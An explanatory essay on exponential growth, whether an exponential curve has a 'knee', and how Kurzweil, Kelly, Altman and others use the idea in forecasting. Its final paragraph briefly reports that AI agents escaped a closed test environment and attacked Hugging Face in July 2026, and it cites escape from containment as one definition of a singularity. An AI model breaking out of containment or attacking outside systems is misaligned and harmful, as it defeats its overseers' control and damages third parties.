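# Exponential growth and the "knee of the curve": whether there is a turning point, and how forecasters should treat it

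## What exponential growth is and what "the knee of the curve" means

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the quantity takes the same time to double whatever its size. Money at compound interest grows this way, and bacteria in fresh broth and infections early in an epidemic do too for a while. On ordinary graph paper, the curve seems to creep along the bottom and then shoot upward, and the place where it seems to turn is popularly called the knee of the curve. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in the early 2000s that information technology was reaching its knee. Critics answered that an exponential curve has no knee. The disagreement matters for forecasting because someone who believes in a knee expects the pace to change, while someone who doesn't will extend the old pace.

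A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with a linear scale, where equal distances represent equal amounts, the curve starts a tenth of a millimetre above the baseline. It reaches 3 millimetres after five years, halfway across the chart, and 5 centimetres after nine. The final year adds the other 5 centimetres. A reader asked to point to the turn would probably choose somewhere around year seven.

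The same eleven numbers form a straight line on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Each doubling takes up one centimetre, so the line doesn't bend at year seven or any other year.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the log scale

The growth rate is the proportional change per unit of time. If $x_t$ is the quantity in year $t$, then

$$r = \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{x_t}, \qquad x_t = x_0(1+r)^t.$$

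The second formula describes exponential growth and holds when $r$ stays constant. The growth rate, $r$, is different from the amount added, which is $r$ times the current amount. In the series above, the growth rate is 100% every year, while the amount added rises from 1 to 512. People say "faster" about both, and much of the argument about knees comes from switching between the two meanings.

The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

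$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)} \approx \frac{70}{\text{growth rate in percent}}.$$

The shortcut works well for small rates. At 2% a year it gives 35 years, which is almost exactly right, and at 7% it gives 10 years, while the true figure is 10.2. At 100% it is well off, giving 0.7 years instead of 1.

Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows why the log scale straightens the curve:

$$\log x_t = \log x_0 + t\,\log(1+r).$$

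This is the equation of a straight line, and its slope depends only on the growth rate. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a level line means no growth. A bend on a log scale therefore means the growth rate has changed.

### Curves that do bend

The simplest such change is a trend break, a lasting shift from one growth rate to another. The quantity grows exponentially at rate $r_1$ up to some date and at rate $r_2$ after it, so its graph on a log scale is two straight lines that meet at a corner.

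An inflection point, unlike a knee, is where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward, or the reverse, so its second derivative $x''$ changes sign. For an exponential $x = x_0e^{gt}$, where $g=\ln(1+r)$ is the continuous growth rate, the second derivative is $g^2x$. This is always positive, so an exponential has no inflection point. On a log scale, it is a straight line.

The S-curve, or logistic curve, does have one. It describes growth towards a ceiling $K$:

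$$x = \frac{K}{1+e^{-g(t-t_m)}}, \qquad \text{growth rate} = g\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right).$$

While $x$ is a tiny fraction of $K$, the growth rate is nearly constant and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The amount added per year peaks at the inflection point, $t_m$, when $x$ has reached half of $K$ and the growth rate has fallen to half its starting value. On a log scale, the S-curve starts as a nearly straight line and gradually flattens, without ever bending upward. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, he described vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits as a cascade of S-curves, in which each new technology takes over as the old one levels off and overall growth remains exponential.

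In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with the level of the quantity, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date $t_c$:

$$x = \frac{C}{t_c-t}, \qquad \text{growth rate} = \frac{1}{t_c-t} = \frac{x}{C}.$$

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit within a century. On a log scale, the curve bends upward until it is vertical. The word "singularity" comes from this kind of curve. Kurzweil uses it for a future period of technical change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) illustrated the word with the function $1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. But he did not claim that technology follows that formula. In his account, growth stays finite at every date and only looks vertical to an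 unaided human.

What he did claim for computing is a "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers on a log scale, expecting a straight line, and got a curve that bent upward. The doubling time, by his reckoning, was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. He fitted the twentieth-century data with

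$$\text{calculations per second per \$1,000} = 10^{\,6\,(3.4)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\,-\,11}.$$

This formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000. The continuous growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century, or roughly 1.2% a year. The curve therefore does bend on a log scale, but so gradually that no year stands out as the turning point.

### The engineer's knee

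Engineers used the word "knee" long before futurists did, and they usually mean a bend in the opposite direction. In *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data*, Fok and Ye (2024) define a knee as the point where a curve levels off after an increase. In a computer system, extra resources add little performance beyond this point, so it is a sensible place to stop adding them. Fok and Ye use "elbow" for curves that bend upward, so Kurzweil's knee is an elbow in their terms.

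The usual way to turn this picture into mathematics is to look for the point of greatest curvature, the place where the direction of the curve changes fastest per unit of length along it. For a curve $y(x)$ the curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{y''}{\left(1+(y')^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

with a negative sign where the curve bends downward. The trouble is that this number depends on the units of both axes. Fok and Ye took an S-curve with a height of about 5, squeezed it into a square of side 1, and found that its peak curvature dropped from 3.74 to 3.31 and that its knee moved to the left. Their remedy is to rescale every data set to the unit square before looking for the knee. That removes the effect of units, but the answer then depends on where the data happen to begin and end. For a machine with a known operating range that may be harmless. It is a much bigger problem for a time series whose right-hand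 edge is today.

Military analysts had similar trouble when they used knees to choose between weapons programmes. *The ‘knee of a curve’* (1999), a paper in the journal *Military Operations Research*, gives two mathematical definitions of a knee. One is the point of maximum curvature, and the other uses the area between the curve and its upper bound. The paper concludes that a knee can help with a decision but cannot settle it. The area method cannot be applied to exponential growth because an exponential curve has no upper bound.

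Engineers do not all use "knee" in the same way, and some use it for a curve that turns upward. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single server, the average time a job spends in the system is the service time divided by $1-u$, where $u$ is the share of time the server is busy. A job takes twice the service time when the server is half busy, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Ley (2009), a specialist in computer capacity, recalled a conference session where an expert advised running systems around the knee of this curve. When Ley asked him how to define and calculate that knee, there was silence, followed by some vague discussion. Unlike an exponential, though, this curve has a vertical limit at 100%, which is set by the machine and stays at the same value however the chart is drawn.

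### What Kurzweil wrote

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that exponential trends existed a thousand years ago, but were at such an early stage that they looked like no trend at all. Any short stretch of an exponential is close to a straight line, so people who judge by recent experience project the current pace forward and underestimate future growth. He called this habit the "intuitive linear" view.

He mentions the knee in that essay when discussing the American economy of the 1990s, arguing that economists' linear models work for a time but break down once the knee arrives. A year later, in a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that an exponential trend looks like nothing at all until it suddenly explodes at the knee, and that many fields were reaching that point.

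The best-known statement about the knee is in Kurzweil's 2005 book, where he writes that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". A linear-scale chart beside the passage shows an exponential curve and a straight line over ten units of time, with the knee labeled. A page earlier, he defines the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable".

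He explained the idea with a parable. Lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. A few weeks later he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, enough to take them from under 1% to the whole surface. The pads grew at the same percentage rate while he was away as in the months when he was watching.

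### Three things the word can mean

Kurzweil's texts use "knee" in three senses, and he does not separate them.

On the chart in the book, the knee is a visible point on the drawn curve. A listener at a talk Kurzweil gave at Microsoft also understood it this way. The resulting blog post, *Kurzweil @ Microsoft*, includes a chart with the knee at about point nine on the horizontal axis, where everyone finally notices that the growth was never linear. The post also points out that an exponential at first runs below the straight line people expect, so a technology can look like a failure while it is exactly on trend.

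The passage on the economy is about a change in the growth rate. Kurzweil argued that productivity was entering its explosive phase, citing growth in American output per worker of 1.6% a year until 1994, 2.4% after that, and 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. If the first two figures describe a lasting shift, they mark a trend break that cut the doubling time from about 44 years to 29. Such a break would show on a log scale whatever the units, and later data could confirm or refute it. The single quarter is weak evidence because quarterly productivity figures vary a lot. An explosive phase is also hard to reconcile with his more general claim that the pace of technical change doubles every decade, since that amounts to steady growth of 7% a year, a smooth exponential with no particular moment when an explosion would begin.

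With the lily pads, the knee is the moment when the effects become large. That moment depends on a threshold, a level that something outside the curve determines, in this case the area of the lake. If the threshold is $M$ and the doubling time is constant, the time left is

$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{M}{x_0}.$$

Kurzweil's figures for the early internet illustrate the same point with a real quantity. The number of connected computers grew from 20,000 to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, and the public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, again in two years, and the growth was obvious. The growth rate was the same in both periods, but the second increase was a thousand times larger, and large relative to the number of potential users.

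Because the formula uses a logarithm, a forecaster can also misjudge the threshold badly and still get the date nearly right. When sceptics suggested that the brain might be far more complex than he assumed, Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold underestimate would delay his date for brain-scale computing by only about 9 years, and a millionfold underestimate by 17. This holds only while the growth continues, and only if the effect depends on computing power.

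Exponential growth can become noticeable at a different time from when its effects become large. As Kurzweil pointed out, anyone who had plotted the internet's growth on a log scale in the 1980s could have noticed it then. The date of noticing therefore depends partly on who is looking and at which chart, but neither affects when the lake fills.

The dispute depends on which of these senses a writer has in mind. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, and other critics treat the knee as a feature of the drawn curve, and object that it moves whenever someone redraws the chart. Kurzweil answered in 2006 that growth can be perfectly smooth and still transform the world once the doublings are large in absolute terms. Other sceptics focus on the growth rate, which they expect to fall because real quantities follow S-curves and reach limits. Those who believe in acceleration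 expect the rate to rise, either gradually, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, or without bound as a finite date approaches, as in hyperbolic growth.

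## The case that an exponential curve has no knee

In September 2005 the blogger Amit Patel objected to the passage about the knee in *The Singularity Is Near*, arguing that exponential curves do not have knees. He wrote that replotting a curve at a different scale moves the apparent knee, which always appears near the right-hand edge, so a reader at any date will think the turn has only just happened. Patel had searched the web for a definition of the knee of an exponential curve and found none. The only other person he found who had raised the problem was the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, in a comment on Jurvetson's own blog.

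Jurvetson argued that a chart of almost any growing quantity drawn today shows a bend in the recent past, after a flat history, and predicted that a chart drawn five years from now will show the bend five years later. In Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), a recorded talk, he presented Kurzweil's century of data on calculations per thousand dollars and pointed out that wars and recessions had not disturbed the trend. His objection is awkward for Kurzweil because it accepts Kurzweil's premise that growth is exponential.

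### Every stretch is a copy of every other

The proof takes one line. Let $x(t) = x_0e^{gt}$ and look at the curve $s$ years later:

$$x(t+s) = x_0e^{g(t+s)} = e^{gs}\,x(t).$$

The factor $e^{gs}$ does not depend on $t$, so moving along the curve by $s$ years has the same effect as multiplying the whole curve by a constant. Anyone who draws a chart already multiplies the curve by a constant when choosing how many units go into a centimetre.

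Suppose the chart-maker always fits the latest value, at date $T$, to the top of the page. The height of the curve at an earlier date, as a share of the page, is then

$$\frac{x(t)}{x(T)} = e^{-g(T-t)},$$

which depends only on how far $t$ lies from the right-hand edge. Charts of the last twenty years of steady growth, drawn in 1900, 1950 and 2000, would be identical apart from the numbers printed along the axes. Whatever looks like a knee on one of them sits at the same distance from the edge on the other two. This is Jurvetson's five years for five years.

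The converse holds as well, and a forecaster may find it more useful. Suppose that shifting some curve by $s$ years always multiplies it by a factor $c(s)$, whatever the starting date, so that $x(t+s)=c(s)\,x(t)$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ and dividing by the original equation gives

$$\frac{x'(t+s)}{x(t+s)} = \frac{x'(t)}{x(t)}.$$

An exponential curve has the same growth rate at every date. If one stretch of a curve differs in shape from the rest by more than a change of vertical scale, the growth rate has changed and the curve is not an exponential.

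Kevin Kelly applied the argument to the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from The Technium, his online book in progress. He wrote that if "singularity" means the nearly vertical end of an exponential on a linear chart, it will appear at whatever date the data stop. He called it a mirage that moves with the observer.

Philip Winston, a programmer who had seen Kurzweil speak, later illustrated this with charts, which Kelly added to the essay. In the first chart, the curve looks vertical thirty years ahead. The next extends the curve by ten years, and the part that had looked vertical now looks flat, with a new vertical stretch at the right edge. Winston extended it by ten years twice more, with the same result. The curve doubles every year, so each extension multiplies the top value by 1,024 and shrinks the old peak to about a thousandth of the chart's height. The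 last chart plots the series on a log scale, where it is a straight line.

### Where the standard methods put the knee

None of this stops people from defining a knee and calculating where it falls. The engineers' usual definition is the point of greatest curvature. For an exponential $y = ae^{gt}$ the slope is $gy$ and the second derivative is $g^2y$, so the curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{g^2y}{(1+g^2y^2)^{3/2}}.$$

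Setting the derivative of the curvature to zero gives $gy = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The curve therefore bends most where its slope is about 0.71, meaning the quantity is growing by 0.71 units per unit of time, so changing either unit moves the point.

Changing the units can move the point of greatest curvature a long way. For a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, that point comes when the quantity reaches 1.02, eleven days into the first year. If the same quantity is counted in thousands, the point comes at 1.02 thousand, at the end of the tenth year. The shift is about ten doublings because 1,000 is roughly $2^{10}$. If the quantity is counted in single units but time is measured in months, the point comes at 3.6 years. On paper, both axes are measured in centimetres, and a square chart of these ten doublings has its greatest curvature at year 6.7, about where the eye would put the knee.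 On a chart of the same height but twice the width, it comes at year 7.7.

Statisticians have the same difficulty when they decide how many groups to sort a data set into. They plot the remaining error against the number of groups and look for the elbow. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) traces the method to a researcher named Thorndike, who was already uneasy about it and imagined his readers asking, "But what about your *units*?" Changing the scale of the axes or the range of group numbers plotted can shift the elbow that people see.

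Kneedle, a standard algorithm for finding knees in data, first rescales the data to the unit square, as Fok and Ye do. It then draws a straight line from the first point to the last and picks the point on the curve farthest from that line. According to the *API Reference* for kneed, a Python version, users must declare an upward-bending curve such as an exponential "convex".

The answer for an exponential can be worked out by hand. Suppose the data cover $n$ doublings, and let $\tau$ run from 0 at the left edge of the square to 1 at the right. The rescaled curve is

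$$y(\tau) = \frac{2^{n\tau}-1}{2^n-1},$$

and it sags below the diagonal $y=\tau$. The sag is greatest where the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, so its slope there is 1:

$$\frac{n\ln 2\cdot 2^{n\tau}}{2^n-1} = 1.$$

Solving for the number of doublings that separate this point from the right-hand edge gives

$$n(1-\tau) \approx \log_2(n\ln 2) = \log_2(0.693\,n).$$

The approximation ignores the 1 in $2^n-1$, which matters only in very short windows. The result depends only on the length of the window, not on the starting value, the unit or the calendar date.

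| Doublings in the window | Doublings from the "knee" to the right edge | Position across the chart | Value at the "knee" as a share of the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 63% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 72% | 14% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 81% | 7% |
| 40 | 4.8 | 88% | 4% |

If a quantity doubles every two years, an analyst who ran Kneedle in 1985 on the previous twenty years of data would have dated the knee to 1979. Another who did the same in 2005 would have dated it to 1999. Each would have placed the knee five and a half years before the analysis, although the growth rate was the same throughout. Doubling the length of the history would move the knee back by only one doubling time, or two years.

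Jurvetson's rule is exact when the window stays the same length. If the analyst keeps the same starting date and adds new data, the knee advances slightly more slowly. Going from ten doublings of data to eleven moves the knee forward by 0.86 of a doubling.

On a log scale, the same algorithm finds no knee in an exponential, because every point lies exactly on the diagonal. If the series contains a trend break, the point farthest from the diagonal is the corner where the two straight lines meet. Changing the units or the window does not move that corner, as long as the window still includes the break. *Response Time Knees and Queues* (2009), a blog post on computer performance, proposes reserving the word "knee" for corners of this kind, where the slope jumps from one value to another. A smooth exponential has no such corner on either scale, and in measured data such a jump suggests that the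 system itself has changed.

### Two objections

Patel had called exponential curves "scale-free", and a reader named Keith Duggar objected that they are not. The function $1/t$ is scale-free in time, because rescaling time by a factor $a$ gives $1/(at)$, which is the original curve times a constant. The same rescaling turns $e^{gt}$ into $e^{gat}$, which has a different growth rate. An exponential therefore has a characteristic time, $1/g$, more commonly expressed as a doubling time.

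Duggar was right about the word, but a doubling time is a length of time, so it can't identify a particular date. Patel's conclusion depends only on the fact that shifting an exponential curve in time is the same as multiplying it by a constant, which is true at every growth rate.

Another reader offered $e^{2t}-e^{t}$ as an exponential expression with a definite knee at $t=-\ln 2$. That curve does turn there at any axis scale, because it falls to a minimum and then rises. But it combines two exponentials with different growth rates, so its own growth rate is not constant.

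Real data are often sums of exponentials with different growth rates, and these sums bend upward on a log-scale chart. Suppose an industry grows by 20% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%, and the industry starts at a hundredth of the size of the rest. Total growth is a little over 2% at first. After 28 years the industry is as large as the rest of the economy, and total growth has reached 11%. The bend appears around that date. The no-knee argument applies to each component but not to the total, so a forecaster who has only the total should find out what its components are before extending the line.

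The second objection is that if the units were not arbitrary, a slope of 1, or the greatest curvature, would mark a definite place on the curve. Some quantities do have a natural unit. A count of the world's computers could be expressed as computers per person. Time needs a natural unit too, and the only one the curve provides is its own doubling time. With time measured in doubling times, the greatest curvature always comes when the quantity reaches 1.02 natural units, or about one computer per person in the example. This knee is therefore a threshold, and its date depends on the unit chosen for the quantity, here the number of people in the world. The growth rate is the same before and after it.

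Even where both axes have natural units, people disagree about how to define the knee. In the queueing curve that Ley examined, time is measured in multiples of the service time and load runs from zero to full capacity. He drew the curve with two different vertical scales, and the knee seemed to be at 70% of capacity on one chart and beyond 90% on the other. He then tried ten definitions from colleagues and the technical literature. The point of greatest curvature was at 0%, and several other definitions gave about 50%. The two that could produce the traditional 70% depended on a cut-off that somebody had picked. His old professor, for example, put the knee where a job waits twice as long as its service takes, which happens at 67%. If he had chosen a wait equal to the service time, the knee would have been at 50%.

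### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, largely agreed with Kurzweil's book but disputed the right-hand edge of a different kind of chart in it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he called the chart, "Countdown to Singularity", a cheat. It plots major events in evolution and technology, and its points run along a nearly straight line across billions of years. Singularity Weblog's *Is the Singularity Steering us Toward the Greatest Inequality in History?* describes the axes of a well-known chart of this type. The horizontal axis is the time since an event, the vertical axis is the gap between that event and the one before it, and both are logarithmic.

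Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended it to the previous month and found that inventions that overturn whole fields should now be arriving about a week apart. This implied that the singularity was due immediately, so he asked why Kurzweil placed it forty years away.

In an email that Drum printed, Kurzweil replied that a log-log plot cannot validly be extended, and that a logarithmic axis of time before the present has no room for the future in any case. A forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, and only after checking that the growth will not run into a limit. When Kelly used Drum's version in his essay, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* and said that such charts were meant only to show that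 change had accelerated in the past.

The algebra supports him on the type of chart. A line at 45 degrees on these axes means that the gap between events is a fixed fraction $c$ of the time before the present. If the present is $t_{\text{now}}$, events then arrive at the rate

$$\frac{1}{c\,(t_{\text{now}}-t)},$$

which is hyperbolic growth. Kelly and Singularity Weblog both describe the line as exponential, but an exponential is straight only when the time axis is linear. The rate in this formula becomes infinite at $t_{\text{now}}$, the day on which someone drew the chart. Drum's figure of one week at a distance of one month puts $c$ at roughly a quarter. An hour before he finished drawing, on the same line, inventions should have been fifteen minutes apart.

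But Drum had extended the line across thirty years that had already passed, not into the future. The inventions of those years could be counted, and they had not come weekly. So the line had stopped describing events, if it ever did. Kurzweil's reply defends his computing forecasts, which use a linear time axis, but it means the milestones chart can't help predict when a singularity might come.

Even the past acceleration may partly reflect how people compile lists of notable events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the intervals between notable events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink to zero within a few decades of his own time, then asked whether human memory had produced the pattern. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, he suggested that people generally give equal amounts of memory to ever longer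 stretches of the past. Someone who remembers equal numbers of events from the last ten years, the ninety before them and the nine hundred before those will plot a line at roughly 45 degrees in any century. Schmidhuber thought this might explain why there have always been many prophets predicting that the end is near.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who compiled one of the best-known lists of milestones, developed a similar doubt about his own data. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reprints a 2012 passage about an acquaintance who told him he should have counted Facebook because it was as important as the internet.

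Kelly's most memorable example depends on this effect. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the milestones chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but any contemporary could take his place.) The example fails if the list of events is fixed. If the gaps between events really did shrink to a quarter of the time remaining before the year 2000, an observer in 1800 would have found recent events still at least fifty years apart, and the line on the chart would have levelled off towards its recent end. To see an imminent singularity, Franklin would have needed his own list, with many eighteenth-century events that later compilers dropped. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture about how people remember, and the claim about exponentials on linear charts does not depend on it. Comparing lists from different centuries could test the conjecture.

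### A special date without a special point

In his 2006 reply, Kurzweil agreed that, from a mathematical perspective, "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity was not a discrete event. He still held that smooth growth can transform the world, as he thought the growth of the internet had.

The no-knee argument cannot refute that claim because the argument is not about effects. Winston recognised this when he discussed his own charts. He wrote that if machine intelligence becomes possible at some amount of computing, growth will pass that amount, however steady the pace may seem to the people living through it. A reader made a similar point to Kelly in 2026, after Kelly had republished his essay. The reader wrote that the charts prove that no point on the curve is special "as a rate", but that a system can reorganise itself abruptly while the quantity driving it changes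 smoothly. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had confused such a change of state with an explosive rise in intelligence. He thought the change of state could come any day.

If a river rises two centimetres an hour, no hour stands out in the record of its level. The town beside it still floods at a particular hour, when the water rises above the bank, so a forecaster has to measure the bank's height to predict when that will happen.

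## The case that smooth growth still transforms the world

Kurzweil made much the same point as the flooding river example when he answered Kelly on 3 May 2006. He argued that smooth growth is still explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". Here "explosive" describes the consequences of the growth. If he is right, forecasters can stop looking for a bend and should ask at what level those consequences occur and whether the curve will reach it.

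He also wrote that the singularity need not involve anything infinite. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes. An outside observer can't see past that boundary, even though nothing there needs to be infinite. He wrote that people can still reason about life after the singularity, but the changes will be so deep that it will be hard to see ahead.

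Kurzweil again used the early internet as evidence. The number of connected computers, he wrote, doubled three times in three years, from 10,000 to 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later it doubled three more times, from 10 million to 80 million, with far larger consequences. He added that the two periods look identical, especially on a log scale.

### Did the two sets of doublings take the same time?

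The first set can be checked against *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992). Mark Lottor, of the research institute SRI International, ran a program called ZONE that went through the internet's directory of names and counted the computers, or hosts, it found. For the early years he used archived copies of the official host table, in which sites registered their machines. *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994) extends the count by two years.

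| Period | Hosts at start | Hosts at end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1981 to Feb 1986 | 213 | 2,308 | 16 months |
| Feb 1986 to Jan 1989 | 2,308 | 80,000 | 7 months |
| Jan 1989 to Oct 1991 | 80,000 | 617,000 | 11 months |
| Oct 1991 to Oct 1993 | 617,000 | 2,056,000 | 14 months |

Lottor's count was 5,089 hosts in November 1986 and 28,174 in December 1987. If the network grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it passed 10,000 hosts around April 1987. It reached 80,000 in January 1989, so the three doublings took about 21 months, not the three years in Kurzweil's account.

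Part of that speed probably reflects how hosts were counted. Lottor warned that faults in other people's software kept ZONE from collecting complete data until around 1988, and by then many hosts had also dropped out of the official host table. If the true doubling time had been 11 months all along, as it was in the next period, the network would have passed 10,000 hosts in the spring of 1986, and the three doublings would have taken 34 months, close to Kurzweil's figure. But the host table listed only 2,308 machines that February, so it would have to have missed about three quarters of them. That is possible, but Lottor doesn't estimate how many were missing.

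Savetz's list ends at 2.2 million hosts in January 1994, too early to cover the second set. By then the doubling time had lengthened to 14 months. At that pace the network would have passed 10 million hosts in mid-1996 and 80 million about three and a half years later, towards the end of 1999. This is only a projection, but it suggests that the later doublings were slower than the earlier ones, perhaps by half.

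With a difference of that size, the two stretches in Kurzweil's example would no longer look identical on a log scale, because the second would be less steep. But his claim about consequences would be stronger. On these figures, the network added about 40,000 hosts a year during the first stretch of three doublings and 20 million a year during the second, a 500-fold increase even though percentage growth had slowed.

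Even with better counts, the example would have a weakness, because the World Wide Web did not exist during the first three doublings. By the second set, it was spreading faster than the network that carried it. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3* lists 23,500 web servers in June 1995, 252,000 a year later and 1.1 million the year after that. So the two periods differed in what people could do online as well as in how many computers they had connected. Kurzweil could plausibly reply that the web caught on because millions of machines were already connected, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the new invention.

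### What a doubling adds

In a series that starts at 1, the $n$-th doubling adds $2^{n-1}$, which is also the level the series has reached by then:

$$2^{n-1} = 1 + \left(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-2}\right).$$

Each doubling adds as much as the starting value plus everything that the earlier doublings added. When the internet grew from 40 million to 80 million hosts, it gained as many as it had accumulated in its whole history until then. The same was true when it grew from 40,000 to 80,000, so the arithmetic of doubling alone can't explain why one increase mattered more than the other.

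The difference appears when growth is compared with a fixed total. Growing from 0.01% to 1% of the total takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, doublings and leaves 99% untouched. Growing from 1% to the whole total takes another 6.6 doublings and the same length of time.

An old riddle illustrates the same point. Lilies on a pond double every day and cover it on day 30, so they cover half of it on day 29. On day 15 they cover about one part in 33,000, and on day 23 they still cover less than 1%. If they can spread into a second pond of the same size, they cover both by day 31.

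The riddle becomes more useful if clearing the pond takes time. Suppose the work takes $L$ days, the doubling time is $T$ and the full pond has area $M$. The owner then has to start when the lilies cover

$$x_{\text{start}} = M\,2^{-L/T}.$$

If lilies spread smoothly across a pond, doubling every day, a job that takes five days has to begin when they cover 3% of the water to be finished before they cover all of it. A ten-day job has to begin at 0.1%, when most owners would see nothing wrong.

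People who work on AI now make this argument by comparing AI to an epidemic. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an account of a conference in Berkeley, reports that an unnamed employee of an AI laboratory compared the present to December 2019, when something odd was happening far away and nobody was sure what to make of it. The comparison is a fair warning against taking comfort from small effects. But it assumes an answer to the harder question of whether the growth will continue. Many small outbreaks die out, and in the first weeks they can look much like the ones that spread.

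### From a threshold to a date

The crossing time used earlier for the lily pads comes from setting the level after $t$ years equal to the threshold $M$:

$$x_0\,2^{t/T} = M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = T\,\log_2\frac{M}{x_0}.$$

A forecaster can estimate $x_0$ and $T$ from past growth but needs other evidence to estimate the threshold, just as someone with data only on the lilies' growth would still need to measure the pond.

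One curve can also have many thresholds. Lottor at first used ZONE to print a wall-sized chart of the internet's domains, but gave up when the chart outgrew the wall. By 1992 his data had almost outgrown the memory of his ageing DECsystem-20 computer. The growth disrupted his work years before most of the public had heard of the internet, and the host counts show no break at either point.

Kurzweil told those who doubted his brain estimate that an error in the threshold has a limited effect on a forecast. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of every doubling. In January 1989, the network had 80,000 hosts, and 10 million was seven doublings away. A forecaster who trusted the seven-month doubling time of the previous three years would have expected 10 million hosts in early 1993, but the count in October 1992 was 1.1 million. Kurzweil's rounder figure of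 one year per doubling would have pointed to the start of 1996, within months of the date that later counts suggest. A twofold error in the threshold would have moved either forecast by a year at most.

Kurzweil did name a threshold for machine intelligence. He told Kelly that he had estimated in four ways how much computing it would take to reproduce what every region of the human brain does. His estimates ranged from $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ calculations per second, and he used the highest. If computing power doubles annually, it grows by that factor of one hundred in less than seven years. He said this covered only the hardware. For the software, he expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, or by about 2026.

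Another example in the same reply is more awkward for him. He wrote that a few small genetic changes separate humans from other primates, among them a larger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a thumb that can handle tools. Chimpanzees sit just below the threshold for understanding their own intelligence because they can't create technology. This shows that a small change can have huge consequences. But an observer who had charted the growth of primate brains would have had no reason to measure how the thumb pivots. The threshold that matters may be in a quantity that nobody has plotted, and even when the right quantity is plotted, its effects may not rise in proportion to it.

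Kurzweil's position therefore yields a forecast only if someone states the threshold in the same units as the curve and the growth rate holds steady until the curve crosses it. Growth must also not hit a ceiling first, a condition Kurzweil accepted in the same reply. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that every such trend eventually levels off, but not necessarily before it reaches the level people care about.

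### Altman's smooth curve

The best-known recent version of the argument is *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and yet is "one smooth curve". This correctly describes an exponential from any point along it, and the same fact led Kelly to call the singularity a mirage. Altman found it reassuring. He expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable", because people soon take each new wonder for granted.

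Altman does not say what quantity the curve in his essay measures, and he does not assume a steady growth rate. He wrote that if AI lets people do a decade of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will be quite different. That speedup would bend the curve upward on a log scale. The curve could still be smooth, as hyperbolic growth is until the finite date at which it becomes infinite. A forecaster can therefore infer very little about the speed of progress from smoothness alone.

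In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A smooth exponential has no special moment, so his claim makes sense only if AI has crossed some threshold. He had already written in 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, complained that as far as he knew, none of the executives who talk about the singularity had defined it. He considered the usual definitions: technology escapes human control, people merge with machines, nobody can foresee what comes next, or someone builds the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, which would surpass every human at every intellectual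 activity. Marcus thought none of these had happened. They could happen decades apart, so a forecast of "the singularity" can't be scored unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI to escape a closed test environment, set its own goals and sustain itself. That July, agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But they were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

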